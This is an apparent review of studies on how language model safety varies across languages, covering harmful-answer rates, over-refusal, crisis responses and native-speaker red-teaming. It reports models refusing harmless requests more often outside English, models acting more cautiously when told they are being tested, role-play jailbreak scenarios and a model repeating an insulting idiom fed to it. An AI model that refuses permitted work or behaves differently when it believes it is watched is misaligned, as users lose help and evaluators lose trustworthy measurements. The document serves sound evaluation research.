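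The data alone can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the language overall (γ) and how much from particular prompts in that language (τ). If every Javanese prompt gets worse answers, Javanese may be hard in general, or each prompt may have its own problem. Zhang and colleagues therefore pick 40 "anchor" prompts that behave most alike across languages, hold their τ close to zero, and assume that most other τ values are small. In simulations, this worked well when the prompt-specific gaps ran equally in both directions. When half the prompts had gaps and all of them made the non-English version harder, 60% of the chosen anchors were unsuitable, which is worse than picking at random. The real data seem to lie between these cases. The estimates of γ and τ therefore depend on assumptions, unlike the raw rates.

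The formula predicts well. When the team hid a random fifth of the results, the formula ranked a safe result above an unsafe one 94% of the time, compared with 89% without τ. When they hid all results for one language, it did so 87.5% of the time, while the best of the simple averages they compared it with reached 70%. However, none of those averages used a prompt's results in the other nine languages, and one that did might have come close to the formula. When they hid all results for one developer, a plain table of how other companies' models handled each prompt in each language did slightly better than the formula (86% against 83%).

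### English as the weakest language

The GPT models in Zhang's data often had their highest rates of harmful answers in Swahili or Javanese. This fits the usual pattern, which the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) also describes. But 22 of the 61 configurations gave harmful answers more often in English than in any of the other nine languages.

| Family | Models | Configurations | Weakest in English | Harmful answers, all languages |
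|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 3 | 12 | 0 | 4.2% to 6.6% |
| Claude | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2.3% to 4.4% |
| Gemini | 6 | 24 | 0 | 3.5% to 11.8% |
| Grok | 4 | 16 | 16 | 5.3% to 28.1% |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2.9% to 3.0% |

The reversal is large in Grok. Over its 16 configurations, 22% of answers were harmful in English and 12% in Bengali. The rates were 35% and 19% for the eight configurations that answer without a reasoning step, and 10% and 7% for the eight that reason first. DeepSeek's overall rate of harmful answers is so low that its gap between English and Bengali is probably small.

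The figure of 22 of 61 configurations makes the pattern sound more widespread than it is, because different settings of one model are close to repeat tests of that model. Two configurations of the same model differed in θ by 0.04 on average, while configurations of different models with similar overall rates differed by 0.47. Counting each model once, 6 of 16 are weakest in English, including 4 Grok models and 2 of the other 12. With ten languages, English would come last for about one model in ten by chance alone, so 2 in 12 is not surprising. Grok also accounts for much of the paper's finding that English was the least safe language overall. It makes up about a quarter of the configurations, and this alone raises the pooled English rate by about 2.5 points relative to Bengali.

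The team repeated the test on part of XSafety and again found 22 reversed configurations, meaning ones that were weakest in English, this time out of 53. Eight fewer of them were Grok configurations and eight more were GPT configurations, so the result for a particular model depends partly on the prompts.

Zhang and colleagues have no explanation for the reversal. Some of the MultiJail prompts may work best in English because people wrote them in that language. The team thinks this is unlikely to be the cause, partly because every model family received the same prompts and only some reversed. This argument isn't decisive, because if translation softened some prompts, the effect would be largest in a permissive model such as Grok. A cautious model would have refused both versions anyway.

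Two more studies found differences between models. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) tested 60 requests based on Nigerian settings, each in four framings, in English and Hausa. GPT-5.1 gave safe answers to 45% of the English prompts and 31% of the Hausa ones. Claude 4.5 Opus was safer in Hausa (45%) than in English (37%), and Gemini 3 Pro differed little between English (25%) and Hausa (28%). With 240 answers per language, the GPT-5.1 difference is probably real, but Claude's could be due to chance. Said and Sani attribute Claude's result to the model refusing when it is unsure, but they didn't test this directly. The other study, on seven African languages, also found fewer harmful answers from Grok outside English, and reports what the model did instead.

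### When not understanding looks like safety

A model that doesn't understand a question can look safe, as Qwen3 did in Yoruba. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, to check Grok's answers for signs of incomprehension, such as a request for a translation or an unrelated reply. It found such signs in 4% of the answers in Javanese, 2% in Swahili, and under 1% in Bengali and in English. Removing these answers changed the rates by less than a point, and English remained 6 to 10 points worse than the three low-resource languages.

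Incomprehension in this plain sense can't explain Grok's reversal on MultiJail. But the check would miss partial incomprehension, because it counted every refusal as genuine, even one from a model that recognised little more than a single alarming word.

Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TukaBench*, used three labels for answers instead of two: harmful, refused and "deflected". A deflected answer neither helps with the request nor clearly declines it, usually because the model misunderstood it. The prompts include translations of a standard English list and new prompts set in African contexts.

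| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, African languages | Refused, English | Refused, African languages | Deflected, English | Deflected, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 23.1% | 9.0% | 72.1% | 78.7% | 4.8% | 12.3% |
| Grok-4.3 | 17.9% | 11.6% | 78.7% | 78.1% | 3.4% | 10.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% | 32.6% | 81.0% | 43.4% | 5.0% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% | 2.4% | 76.0% | 53.6% | 21.9% | 44.0% |
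| GPT-3.5 | 39.9% | 38.1% | 56.3% | 17.8% | 3.8% | 44.1% |

Grok-4's harmful answers fell by 14 points in the African languages. Rises in refusals and in deflections (replies that missed or avoided the question) each accounted for about half of that drop. Grok-4.3's refusals didn't rise, so deflections accounted for its whole drop in harmful answers. GPT-3.5 had almost no gap in harmful answers, but its refusals fell from 56% to 18%. A researcher who counted only harmful answers would have concluded that GPT-3.5 was equally safe across languages.

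Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful replies nearly 19 percentage points more often in the African languages than in English, even though a quarter of its African-language replies were deflections. Among the replies that either helped or refused, about 15% were harmful in English and 43% in the African languages.

Some of Gemini's deflections were probably cautious answers that stopped short of outright refusal, rather than failures to understand the prompt. Gemini deflected 22% of the English prompts, which it surely understood.

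### Translation errors and unstable answers

Poor translation explains little of τ, the prompt-specific gap. Automatic scores of translation quality correlated with τ at only about −0.10, so they account for roughly 1% of its variance. Ratings of 945 translated prompts by native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali were even less related to τ. Consistent with this, Deng's team found that ChatGPT's results hardly changed when they replaced human translations with machine ones.

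The 1% figure covers only differences between prompts within a language. If a translator made all the Javanese prompts slightly too mild, the formula would attribute most of the effect to γ. The automatic scores are also crude, since their correlation with the native speakers' judgements was only 0.29 in Bengali and 0.09 in Chinese.

Individual mistranslations can still distort the results substantially. The native speakers rated 40 of the 945 prompts as poor or unintelligible. In Bengali, a question about hot-wiring a car had become one about warming it up. The hot-wiring prompt accounts for 7 of the 15 largest τ values in the study, each in a different language. Zhang and colleagues report that the largest gaps cluster in physical crimes, with theft at the top, but the result for theft depends mostly on this one prompt. Without its seven entries, the average τ for theft among the 100 largest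 gaps would fall from 4.0 to about 2.1, slightly below the average for discrimination.

Some gaps remained when the translation was perfect. The native speakers reviewed 30 such prompts with extreme τ values and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to American Social Security numbers. Self-harm accounted for only 3 of the 100 largest gaps, and about 95% of answers in that category were safe, meaning that they withheld harmful help.

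Answers in low-resource languages were also less stable. More prompts in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali got a mixture of safe and unsafe answers over ten attempts. Asking each question once can still estimate the average rate of unsafe answers, but it doesn't reliably show which prompts are dangerous. Users can also ask again. If a model answers a prompt safely nine times out of ten, someone who asks ten times has about a 65% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

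### One question in twelve Indic languages

For *IndicSafe* (2026), Pattnayak and Chowdhuri had native speakers translate 500 English prompts, on subjects such as caste, religion and health rumours, into 12 South Asian languages. They tested ten models and had GPT-4o label every answer as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. A model's answers to all 12 versions of a prompt got the same label only 12.8% of the time.

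This measure is very strict because a single different label out of 12 counts as disagreement. If each version independently had an 84% chance of getting the prompt's usual label, all 12 would match only about 12% of the time. The paper's separate consistency scores for each model are much higher, from 58% for Mistral 7B to 85% for Grok-3.

The labels also overlap. The grading instructions let GPT-4o label an appropriate refusal either "safe" or a "refusal", so a model could decline the same way in Hindi and Odia and still seem inconsistent. Factual mistakes counted as unsafe. GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was moderate to good (a kappa of 0.64), so some of the disagreement between languages must come from the grading.

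Another problem is that a fixed limit on answer length can cut off an answer in Odia that would have fitted in English, because many non-Latin scripts need more tokens for the same content. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri allowed only 200 tokens, and their guidelines for human graders list incomplete answers as ambiguous. In Odia, 54% of Qwen 1.5's answers were labelled ambiguous. A longer limit would probably lower that share, but it's impossible to tell by how much.

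Safe rates varied much more between models than between languages. Grok-3's answers were labelled safe 84% of the time and Qwen 1.5's 5%, while the standard deviation of each model's safe rate across the languages was 4 to 14 points. Grok-3 also had the lowest unsafe rate, 1%, which is very different from Grok's results on MultiJail. All 60,000 answers were to prompts in Indic languages, so the study can't show whether any model was safer in English.

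### Refusing harmless requests

*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) translated different parts of each prompt separately. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of the prompts in every combination of languages, so it had essentially no language gap. The study had only 50 usable harmless prompts, too few to determine how far its results were specific to harmful content.

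Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, used 199 harmful and 200 harmless prompts in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. These are the refusal rates when each prompt followed a plain opening line calling the model a helpful assistant, with the five Indic languages averaged:

| Model | Harmful refused, English | Harmful refused, Indic | Harmless refused, English | Harmless refused, Indic |
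|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.9% | 83.1% | 1.0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.9% | 68.4% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 75.9% | 69.4% | 2.5% | 9.8% |
| Sarvam-M | 82.4% | 79.1% | 1.5% | 5.4% |

Gemma refused harmful prompts more often in the Indic languages than in English, while the two Qwen models refused them less often. Every model refused harmless prompts more often in every Indic language than in English, and all 20 differences were statistically significant in the combined results from the five opening texts tested. The Qwen models therefore did worse in the Indic languages on both kinds of prompt. Gemma's apparent advantage partly reflects general caution, especially in Kannada, where it refused 93% of the harmful prompts but also 14.5% of the harmless ones.

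Some of these "refusals" were probably bad answers. The grader counted any reply without substantive help as a refusal, which penalises a model that writes poor Telugu. A native Telugu speaker disagreed with 68 of 320 labels, and in every case the grader had marked a refusal where the speaker saw an attempt to help. Grading errors can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern also appears in Hindi, where a native speaker agreed with 96% of the labels. The Hindi gaps are small, however. Gemma refused 5 of the 200 harmless prompts in Hindi and 2 in English.

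The study's main question was whether models behave differently when told they are being tested. An opening text announcing a formal safety evaluation raised refusals of harmful prompts by 14 percentage points in the Indic languages and 11 in English, which closed the average gap between them. It also raised refusals of harmless prompts, from 6.9% to 11.3% in the Indic languages but by only about a point in English.

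That opening text also includes a warning that unsafe responses will count as failures, so it may work as an instruction to be careful. A subtler comparison kept the notice that answers were being logged and changed only the stated reviewer. Naming a safety team as the reviewer raised refusals of harmful prompts by about 5 points. Ordinary benchmarks don't usually include a statement that the model is being tested, and the study doesn't show how often these models recognise a test without being told.

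Chatbots often refuse harmless prompts more in other languages than in English, but not always. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) measured this over-refusal with harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones. Olmo, an open American model, refused 10% of them in English and 48% in Czech. A Llama model refused 6% in English and 21% in Bengali. But Apertus, an open Swiss model, refused 21% in English and only 5% in Bengali. The stronger evidence for higher over-refusal outside English comes from open models, mostly small or medium-sized ones. In five large models, Kanepajs and colleagues found no link between over-refusal and the amount of text available in a language.

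### Direct requests, role-play and answers cut short

The type of prompt can reverse the direction of a gap within a single model. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, translated several English benchmarks into 11 languages and tested two small open models. One set of prompts, XSTest, has short, direct questions, 200 of them unsafe and 250 safe. Another has 90 harmful requests inside long scenarios, often role-play, that someone wrote to get around a model's safeguards. These are the refusal rates for harmful prompts in five of the languages:

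| Model and prompt type | English | Hindi | Russian | Turkish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct | 97.5% | 86.4% | 93.7% | 69.5% | 91.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, long scenarios | 28.9% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 20.0% | 42.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, direct | 81.5% | 83.9% | 83.1% | 75.1% | 80.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, long scenarios | 18.9% | 58.9% | 28.9% | 24.4% | 18.9% |

Llama refused direct requests less often outside English, and the drop was significant in 9 of the 11 languages. It refused the long scenarios more often in several languages. In Bengali, its refusals of direct requests fell by 17 points and its refusals of the scenarios rose by 28. Qwen handled direct harmful requests about equally well in most languages, but it refused 13% to 24% of the safe questions outside English, compared with 6% in English.

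Al Sahili and colleagues doubt that the models are really safer against role-play in other languages. Even when the models didn't refuse, their answers to the scenarios were less harmful outside English. On a scale of 0 to 100, Llama's average harm score fell from 73 to 51 and Qwen's from 73 to 55. The researchers attribute this to the models being worse at following long, complicated framings in those languages. If so, this protection could disappear as the models' language skills improve.

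Cut-off answers may also partly explain the lower harm scores. The team limited answers to 768 tokens, and more of the non-English answers hit the limit. A truncated answer usually contains less usable detail, so it gets a lower harm score. Truncation is a poor explanation for the higher refusal rates, because a model normally refuses in its first sentence or two. On a separate set of direct requests, Llama's harm score rose from 1.5 in English to 8.0 in Turkish. That increase is more convincing because truncation would have pushed the Turkish score down.

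No bilingual reader had checked the translations when the paper appeared. After translation, an automatic judge rated as harmless 6.7% of the prompts it had rated harmful in English, but it also misjudged 11% of the English prompts, so the 6.7% figure is weak evidence about translation quality. The contrast between prompt types also comes from only two models, both from 2024, and 90 long prompts.

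Setting a separate length limit for each language reduces truncation but doesn't always eliminate it. Garg and colleagues did this, and most of their models rarely reached the limit. However, 12% to 22% of Qwen 2.5 72B's answers to harmful prompts were still cut off in Tamil, Telugu and Kannada, compared with none in English.

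## Tests of self-harm and mental-health conversations

Most refusal tests would count a reply as safe even if it told a suicidal person only that the chatbot couldn't help. Researchers have begun to test crisis response directly, but few of them compare languages, and those comparisons mostly concern how a model rates a person's distress rather than what it says to that person.

### Why refusal is the wrong measure

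*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on about 3,250 posts from three collections of social-media writing on suicide and self-harm. The largest collection comes from r/SuicideWatch, an English-language Reddit forum, and the study does not compare languages. An LLM judge recorded whether each answer engaged with the person and checked it for 29 faults, such as overlooking the person's distress, giving wrong information or agreeing with a harmful belief.

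Most of the models rarely refused. Depending on the collection, Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini failed to engage with 21% to 28% of the posts, Llama 3.1 8B with 10% to 19%, and GPT-4o mini with 3% to 7%. But on the Reddit posts, the share of answers with at least one fault ranged from 18% to 64% across the models. Goel and colleagues attribute this mainly to the models overlooking what the person had written, and partly to refusals.

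The models engaged more when told that a post was about suicide, but their answers did not improve. On the Reddit posts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 13% to 1%, while the share of its answers with a fault rose from 56% to 72%. On posts from X, Gemma 3 27B gave wrong information in 63% of its answers, up from 14%. The wrong information included irrelevant or unreliable sources of support.

A protocol that clinicians helped write worked much better. It gives the model instructions for acknowledging distress, checking whether the person is safe right now and connecting them with support. On its own, it significantly lowered the share of faulty answers in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and collection, and the models that had refused most often refused less. The team also tried to suppress refusal directly by removing the refusal direction from a model's internal activity. The results below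 are for a sample of Reddit posts chosen to include many that the model had refused to answer.

| What the researchers did | Llama 3.1 8B: refused | Llama 3.1 8B: answers with a fault | Phi-4-mini: refused | Phi-4-mini: answers with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.0% | 48.2% | 35.3% | 44.7% |
| Suppressed refusal | 0.3% | 71.9% | 18.6% | 71.4% |
| Added the protocol and labels for the post | 0.5% | 2.8% | 1.7% | 2.9% |

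With refusal suppressed, both models engaged more often and gave worse answers. They also became less likely to mention suicide or self-harm at all.

The protocol's effect may be somewhat smaller than it looks. The same team wrote the protocol and adapted the list of faults used for marking, so the two probably overlap. In addition, the judge was a small model, GPT-5 nano. Even so, a fall from 48% to 3% is too large to dismiss.

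A difference in refusal rates between languages is hard to interpret for self-harm and mental-health messages. If a model refused fewer suicidal messages in Hindi than in English, it might be engaging better in Hindi, or it might have missed what the person was saying. Researchers have to read the replies to tell which.

### A test of whole conversations in Mexican Spanish

*EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tests longer conversations. One model plays a person seeking help, using one of 140 scenarios and one of 34 invented profiles, and responds to what the chatbot says. For example, the simulated person can turn down a helpline and ask for something else. A judge model from a different company then scores the whole conversation from 1 to 10 on up to 19 criteria, including whether the chatbot identified the crisis, offered suitable local help and kept reassessing the risk.

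Chacón Sartori wrote the test for two countries, with 102 scenarios in Mexican Spanish and 38 in American English. To get full marks, a chatbot must refer a user in Mexico to a Mexican service such as Línea de la Vida or SAPTEL, and a user in the United States to the 988 line.

All of EMPATH's published results are for Mexican Spanish. Chacón Sartori has not reported any results from its English half, so EMPATH doesn't yet measure a gap between the two languages. The Spanish results do show that such a gap would be hard to measure.

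GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 8.8, 8.6 and 8.1. When the same judge used a stricter scheme, with five yes-or-no questions for each point, the averages fell to 7.0, 7.6 and 6.8, which put Claude first instead of GPT-5.5. Under the looser scheme, 93% of a second judge's scores were within one point of the first's. But two judges can share biases, and both were probably too generous.

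Scores also changed a lot when Chacón Sartori repeated the same scenario. Over five runs, Claude's score for offering crisis resources ranged from 2 to 10. GPT-5.5 scored 6 for noticing a crisis in the first run but averaged 9.4 over five more. In another scenario, an older man mentions that his father beat him as a child and then changes the subject. DeepSeek brought the abuse up again, uninvited, in three of ten runs.

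Claude's scores for crisis resources had a standard deviation of 3 points, so a single conversation in each language would show almost nothing about a gap between them. A researcher would need about 70 conversations in each language to measure the gap to within one point.

It's also unclear how well the scores match expert opinion. In a side study with a different judge model and two other chatbots, two psychologists compared pairs of conversations and chose the better one in each. The judge agreed with one psychologist 76% of the time and with the other 60%, on small samples. The psychologists agreed with each other only 47% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Chacón Sartori works for MindSurf, which has its own emotional-support system, but the main results don't include it.

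### Stigma and severity in Chinese and English

Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o and Qwen3 32B standard questionnaires in English and Chinese about attitudes to mental illness. Higher scores mean more stigma. Both languages have plenty of training text, so a lack of data is unlikely to explain any difference between them.

| What the questionnaire measures (scale) | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Chinese | Qwen3, English | Qwen3, Chinese |
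|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shame about seeking help (1–5) | 2.33 | 2.86 | 2.20 | 2.41 |
| Attitudes of health professionals (1–5) | 1.75 | 2.20 | 2.40 | 2.56 |
| Reactions to people in short descriptions (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.92 | 2.91 | 3.12 |
| What most people think of depression (1–6) | 2.21 | 2.73 | 3.00 | 3.14 |
| Own view of depression (1–6) | 1.33 | 1.55 | 2.00 | 2.44 |
| What most people think of former patients (1–7) | 3.65 | 3.85 | 3.30 | 3.30 |
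| Own view of people with mental illness (1–7) | 4.39 | 4.44 | 4.38 | 4.53 |

The Chinese score was higher in 13 of the 14 comparisons and equal in the other. Xu and Hu give effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A d of 0.2 is conventionally considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For shame about seeking help, d was 1.09 for GPT-4o and 0.27 for Qwen3. For professional attitudes, it was 0.58 for GPT-4o and 0.20 for Qwen3. GPT-4o's difference on the last questionnaire in the table was negligible, with a d of 0.06.

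The differences between languages are consistent in direction, but the statistical tests make them look more certain than they are. Xu and Hu asked each question 100 times in each language, at a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer every time. The effective sample size is therefore closer to the number of questions, which is only 10 for the questionnaire on shame.

The meaning of the answers is also debatable. Two of the questionnaires ask what most people think. If stigma is more common in China, as the research Xu and Hu cite suggests, a higher score there could be accurate. This doesn't apply to questions about the model's own view, but a model that expresses stigma in a questionnaire might still be kind to a user.

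In the second half of the study, Xu and Hu had GPT-4o and Qwen3 look for stigmatising content in conversations between a user and a chatbot. GPT-4o found 47% of the stigmatising conversations in English and 43% in Chinese, and Qwen3 found 55% and 44%. When either model flagged a conversation, it was right about 93% of the time in both languages. A company that used Qwen3 to check its chatbot's conversations would therefore miss a larger share of the stigmatising ones in Chinese than in English.

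In the other task, the models sorted social-media posts into four levels of depression. GPT-4o rated 43 posts too low in Chinese but not in English, and 11 too low in English but not in Chinese. For Qwen3, the numbers were 46 and 17. The Chinese ratings were lower across the whole range. This made them slightly more accurate for people with little or no depression, whom both models tended to rate too high. It made them less accurate for people with moderate or severe depression, whom it is more dangerous for a screening tool to underrate.

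Neither model chose the right level for most posts in either language. GPT-4o was right for 45% of the posts in English and 43% in Chinese, and Qwen3 for 45% and 42%. Xu and Hu translated the posts from English into Chinese with DeepL, which could have made some posts sound milder. A second translation method gave broadly the same pattern, though the size of the effect varied.

### Detecting depression and suicidal thoughts in six languages

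A chatbot has to notice suicidal thoughts before it can respond to them. Raihan, Puspo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Mental Health*, tested seven models on eight existing sets of posts, four about depression and four about suicidal thoughts. People wrote the posts in Arabic, Bengali, Spanish, Portuguese, Russian and Thai, so the results don't depend on translation.

The scores below are for detecting suicidal thoughts, with prompts that ask the model to reason step by step. F1 combines the share of suicidal posts that a model finds with the share of the posts it flags that are suicidal, and a perfect score is 1. The last column shows the best earlier result, from a program trained specifically for the task.

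| Language | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.2 11B | Ministral 8B | Earlier specialised program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| Thai | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| Arabic | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| Spanish | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.79 |

The large commercial models did well and the small open ones did badly, much as in the refusal tests. But the study has no English posts, so it can't show whether models do worse in other languages than in English. Scores are also hard to compare across the languages it does cover. Models scored lowest in Spanish, although they have seen far more Spanish than Thai. The likely reason is the Spanish data, which is the smallest set, with about 1,000 posts, and gave even the specialised program trouble.

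Raihan and colleagues also translated every post into English and back again, and tested the models on the result. With the step-by-step prompts, GPT-4o's score fell by exactly 0.07 on all eight sets and Claude's by exactly 0.06. These figures don't support their conclusion that scores fell more in Spanish and Arabic, where the translations were worse. On one measure of how well the meaning survived, Portuguese scored 0.86 and Spanish only 0.36. Such different translations should not cause identical losses, so these results need checking before anyone relies on them.

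A chatbot that recognises suicide risk can still reply harmfully. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 simulated conversations with people who were thinking about or planning suicide. Grok 4.3 properly recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations, but in 83% of them an LLM judge counted five or more instances of harmful behaviour, such as agreeing with hopeless beliefs or taking the place of professional care. The figure was 17% for GPT-5.5, 10% for Claude Sonnet 5, and between 77% and 93% for the companion apps Character.AI and Replika.

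### Expressions of distress that translation loses

People often talk about suicide without using the word. In one of EMPATH's Spanish scenarios, a woman insists she is fine, just a bit tired, but mentions in passing that she has not eaten for three days, has given her cat away and has cancelled her therapy because there is no point. The chatbot has to respond to those details rather than to her reassurance.

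Chatbots often fail to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk, even without a language barrier. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots in simulated conversations with teenagers, using scenarios by American clinicians. The chatbots failed in 52% of the cases where such signs came up. Telling them that the user was a teenager and that safety came first lowered their overall failure rate from 43% to 25%, but the rate for indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. Some of the chatbots write out their reasoning before replying, and they often mentioned a warning sign there without treating it as a risk.

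Warning signs of suicide risk can differ between languages. Researchers and companies use lists of suicide-related words and phrases to find posts by people at risk. In *Lexicography Saves Lives (LSL)*, Schoene, Ortega and colleagues (2024) machine-translated an English list of 50 such terms into 200 languages. At least two native speakers then checked the translations in each of five languages.

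| Language | Meaning kept (1 to 4) | Share of phrases that speakers would connect with suicidal thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Galician | 3.48 | 96% |
| Danish | 3.74 | 86% |
| Catalan | 3.68 | 80% |
| German | 3.12 | 74% |
| Finnish | 2.80 | 48% |

The program translated the English "suicide letter" word for word into German as "Selbstmordbrief". This is grammatical, but Germans would nearly always write "Abschiedsbrief" (farewell letter), so a filter that searches for "Selbstmordbrief" would miss someone who used the usual word.

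Translating a list of English expressions misses those that exist only in other languages. For example, a Danish speaker can say that someone has put down their wooden clogs, meaning that they have died, and Turkish has a similar phrase about horseshoes. Schoene and colleagues therefore asked the native speakers to add their own expressions, but only the Danish and Finnish speakers did. The five languages rated in the study are all European, and the other 195 languages have no ratings.

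Xu and Hu cite psychiatric research finding that Chinese and other East Asian patients describe depression through physical complaints more than Western patients do. A chatbot trained mainly on English descriptions of depression might treat poor sleep and a tight chest as purely physical problems. Xu and Hu's experiment can't test this because its Chinese posts were translated from posts by English speakers.

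Tests that use matched prompts could easily underestimate the safety gap between languages, because translated messages leave out the expressions that a model is most likely to miss.

Xu and Abdullah (2026), in *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets*, tested the common shortcut of changing only the nationality and language in English patient profiles. They used profiles of 12 invented patients with different levels of depression, which other researchers had validated in English. The patients talked to an AI therapist in English, Mandarin, Hindi or Bengali. Five models then read the conversations of two patients at a time and judged which patient was more depressed. There were 66 pairs in each language, and guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

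| Model judging severity | English | Mandarin | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 86.4% | 87.9% | 92.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93.8% | 84.9% | 83.3% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 98.2% | 84.6% | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 89.4% | 80.3% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1% | 75.8% | 65.4% | 45.5% |

Every model did best in English. The small models' mistakes were also more serious in the other languages. All of DeepSeek R1's errors in English were between patients in the same severity category, but in Bengali over three quarters were between patients in different categories.

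Xu and Abdullah conclude that changing the nationality and language isn't enough, because the new conversations can lose the signs of how depressed the patient is. That may be partly true, but their results suggest that the small models are the bigger problem, at least in Bengali. GPT-4o mini was right about 61 of the 66 Bengali pairs, only two fewer than in English, so the signs must have been there. Llama did no better than guessing on the same conversations.

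No clinician or native speaker checked the conversations, so they could be clear to a model but unlike what a depressed person in Dhaka would say. If so, a chatbot could pass a test built from them but fail with real users.

### Health questions in other languages

Studies of ordinary health questions give some idea of how the gap between English and other languages has changed. In 2024, Scientific American's *Chatbots Struggle to Answer Medical Questions in Widely Spoken Languages* described an early study in which researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology asked GPT-3.5 more than 2,000 health questions in four languages. About 10% of the answers were unacceptable in English, 20% in Spanish, 23% in Chinese and 45% in Hindi. GPT-3.5 graded its own answers, and people checked some of the grades. Translation errors may have widened the gap for Chinese and Hindi.

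Alomair, Alsuwayq and colleagues (2026) tested much newer chatbots in *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice*. In March 2026 they asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot 23 questions about taking diabetes medicines while fasting, in English and Arabic, and repeated the questions two weeks later. A native speaker wrote the Arabic versions. The answers fully followed the medical guideline 77% of the time in English and 78% in Arabic, and language had no statistically significant effect on accuracy, completeness or safety.

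This doesn't show that the chatbots are equally safe in both languages, because the study was too small to rule out a substantial gap. In English, 8% of answers (11 of 138) were harmful or contradicted the guideline, compared with 14% in Arabic (19 of 138). A simple 95% interval for the difference runs from about 2 points lower in Arabic to 13 points higher. On the separate safety scale, however, the average was slightly higher in Arabic.

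The three chatbots also differed. ChatGPT gave 7 harmful answers in English and 5 in Arabic, while Gemini gave 2 in English and 8 in Arabic. These numbers are too small to rank the chatbots. Advice about diabetes medicines is also a poor guide to how chatbots respond to people in crisis, because guidelines usually contain a correct answer and the patient asks for it openly.

### How few crisis tests compare languages

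The larger crisis tests give little information about language. Liao and colleagues, most of whom work for a Singapore government agency, designed their simulated users for Singapore, where people speak English, Mandarin, Malay, Tamil and Singlish. They don't break down their main results by language, and they list multilingual settings as future work. Mock and colleagues also leave conversations in other languages for future work.

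Even reviews of the field can overlook language. Liao and colleagues discuss seven earlier mental-health tests, including VERA-MH, which simulates patients over several turns. They single out three shortcomings: the tests don't cover finished products, don't separate suicidal thoughts from plans, and don't follow a user over a long conversation. Mock and colleagues compare their own test with six others, including the 718-item DistressBench, by users' ages, number of items and whether clinicians wrote the scenarios, but not by language. According to Chacón Sartori, the largest published mental-health test is limited, by its makers' own account, to single exchanges in English.

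| Study | What the researchers score | Languages they compare |
|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Replies to posts about suicide and self-harm | None |
| Chacón Sartori | Whole conversations | None, only Mexican Spanish |
| Liao and colleagues | Whole conversations | None reported separately |
| Mock and colleagues | Whole conversations | None |
| Xu and Hu | Questionnaire answers, and ratings of posts and conversations | English and Chinese |
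| Raihan and colleagues | Detection of depression and suicidal thoughts | Six, but not English |
| Xu and Abdullah | Ratings of simulated patients | English, Mandarin, Hindi and Bengali |

The four studies that score chatbot replies to people in distress don't compare languages. The two that compare English with other languages score only how a model rates or describes distress. So none of the seven studies can show whether a suicidal person gets a worse reply in Hindi than in English, or how often a chatbot directs them to a helpline they can't use.

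EMPATH could provide a first comparison fairly soon, because its English scenarios and marking scheme already exist. But it has 38 English scenarios and 102 Spanish ones, so most of the Spanish scenarios have no English counterpart. A fair test would use only matching scenarios, run each one many times, and have clinicians who speak the language check some of the scores.

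## Red-teaming and joint government tests with native speakers

Translation can remove the harmful meaning from a prompt, as happened with two of the Latvian prompts that Kanepajs and colleagues used. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, a joint test by nine government participants, translators used the ordinary Malay word for copying when they translated an English prompt about forging handwriting.

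Native speakers can catch such changes and also know what counts as harm where they live. In the same exercise, the Cantonese annotator judged answers for Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. T. S. Eliot's poems are out of copyright in Canada, so a prompt about reproducing one no longer tested whether a chatbot would respect copyright.

Native speakers can also write prompts that no translated list would contain. In a 2024 challenge run by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Thai participants asked a model about an idiom that compares a person to an old hen and a snakehead fish. The idiom usually describes someone clever or experienced, but the participants gave the model a false meaning that insulted older women, and the model repeated it. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) counts this as a success for the testers.

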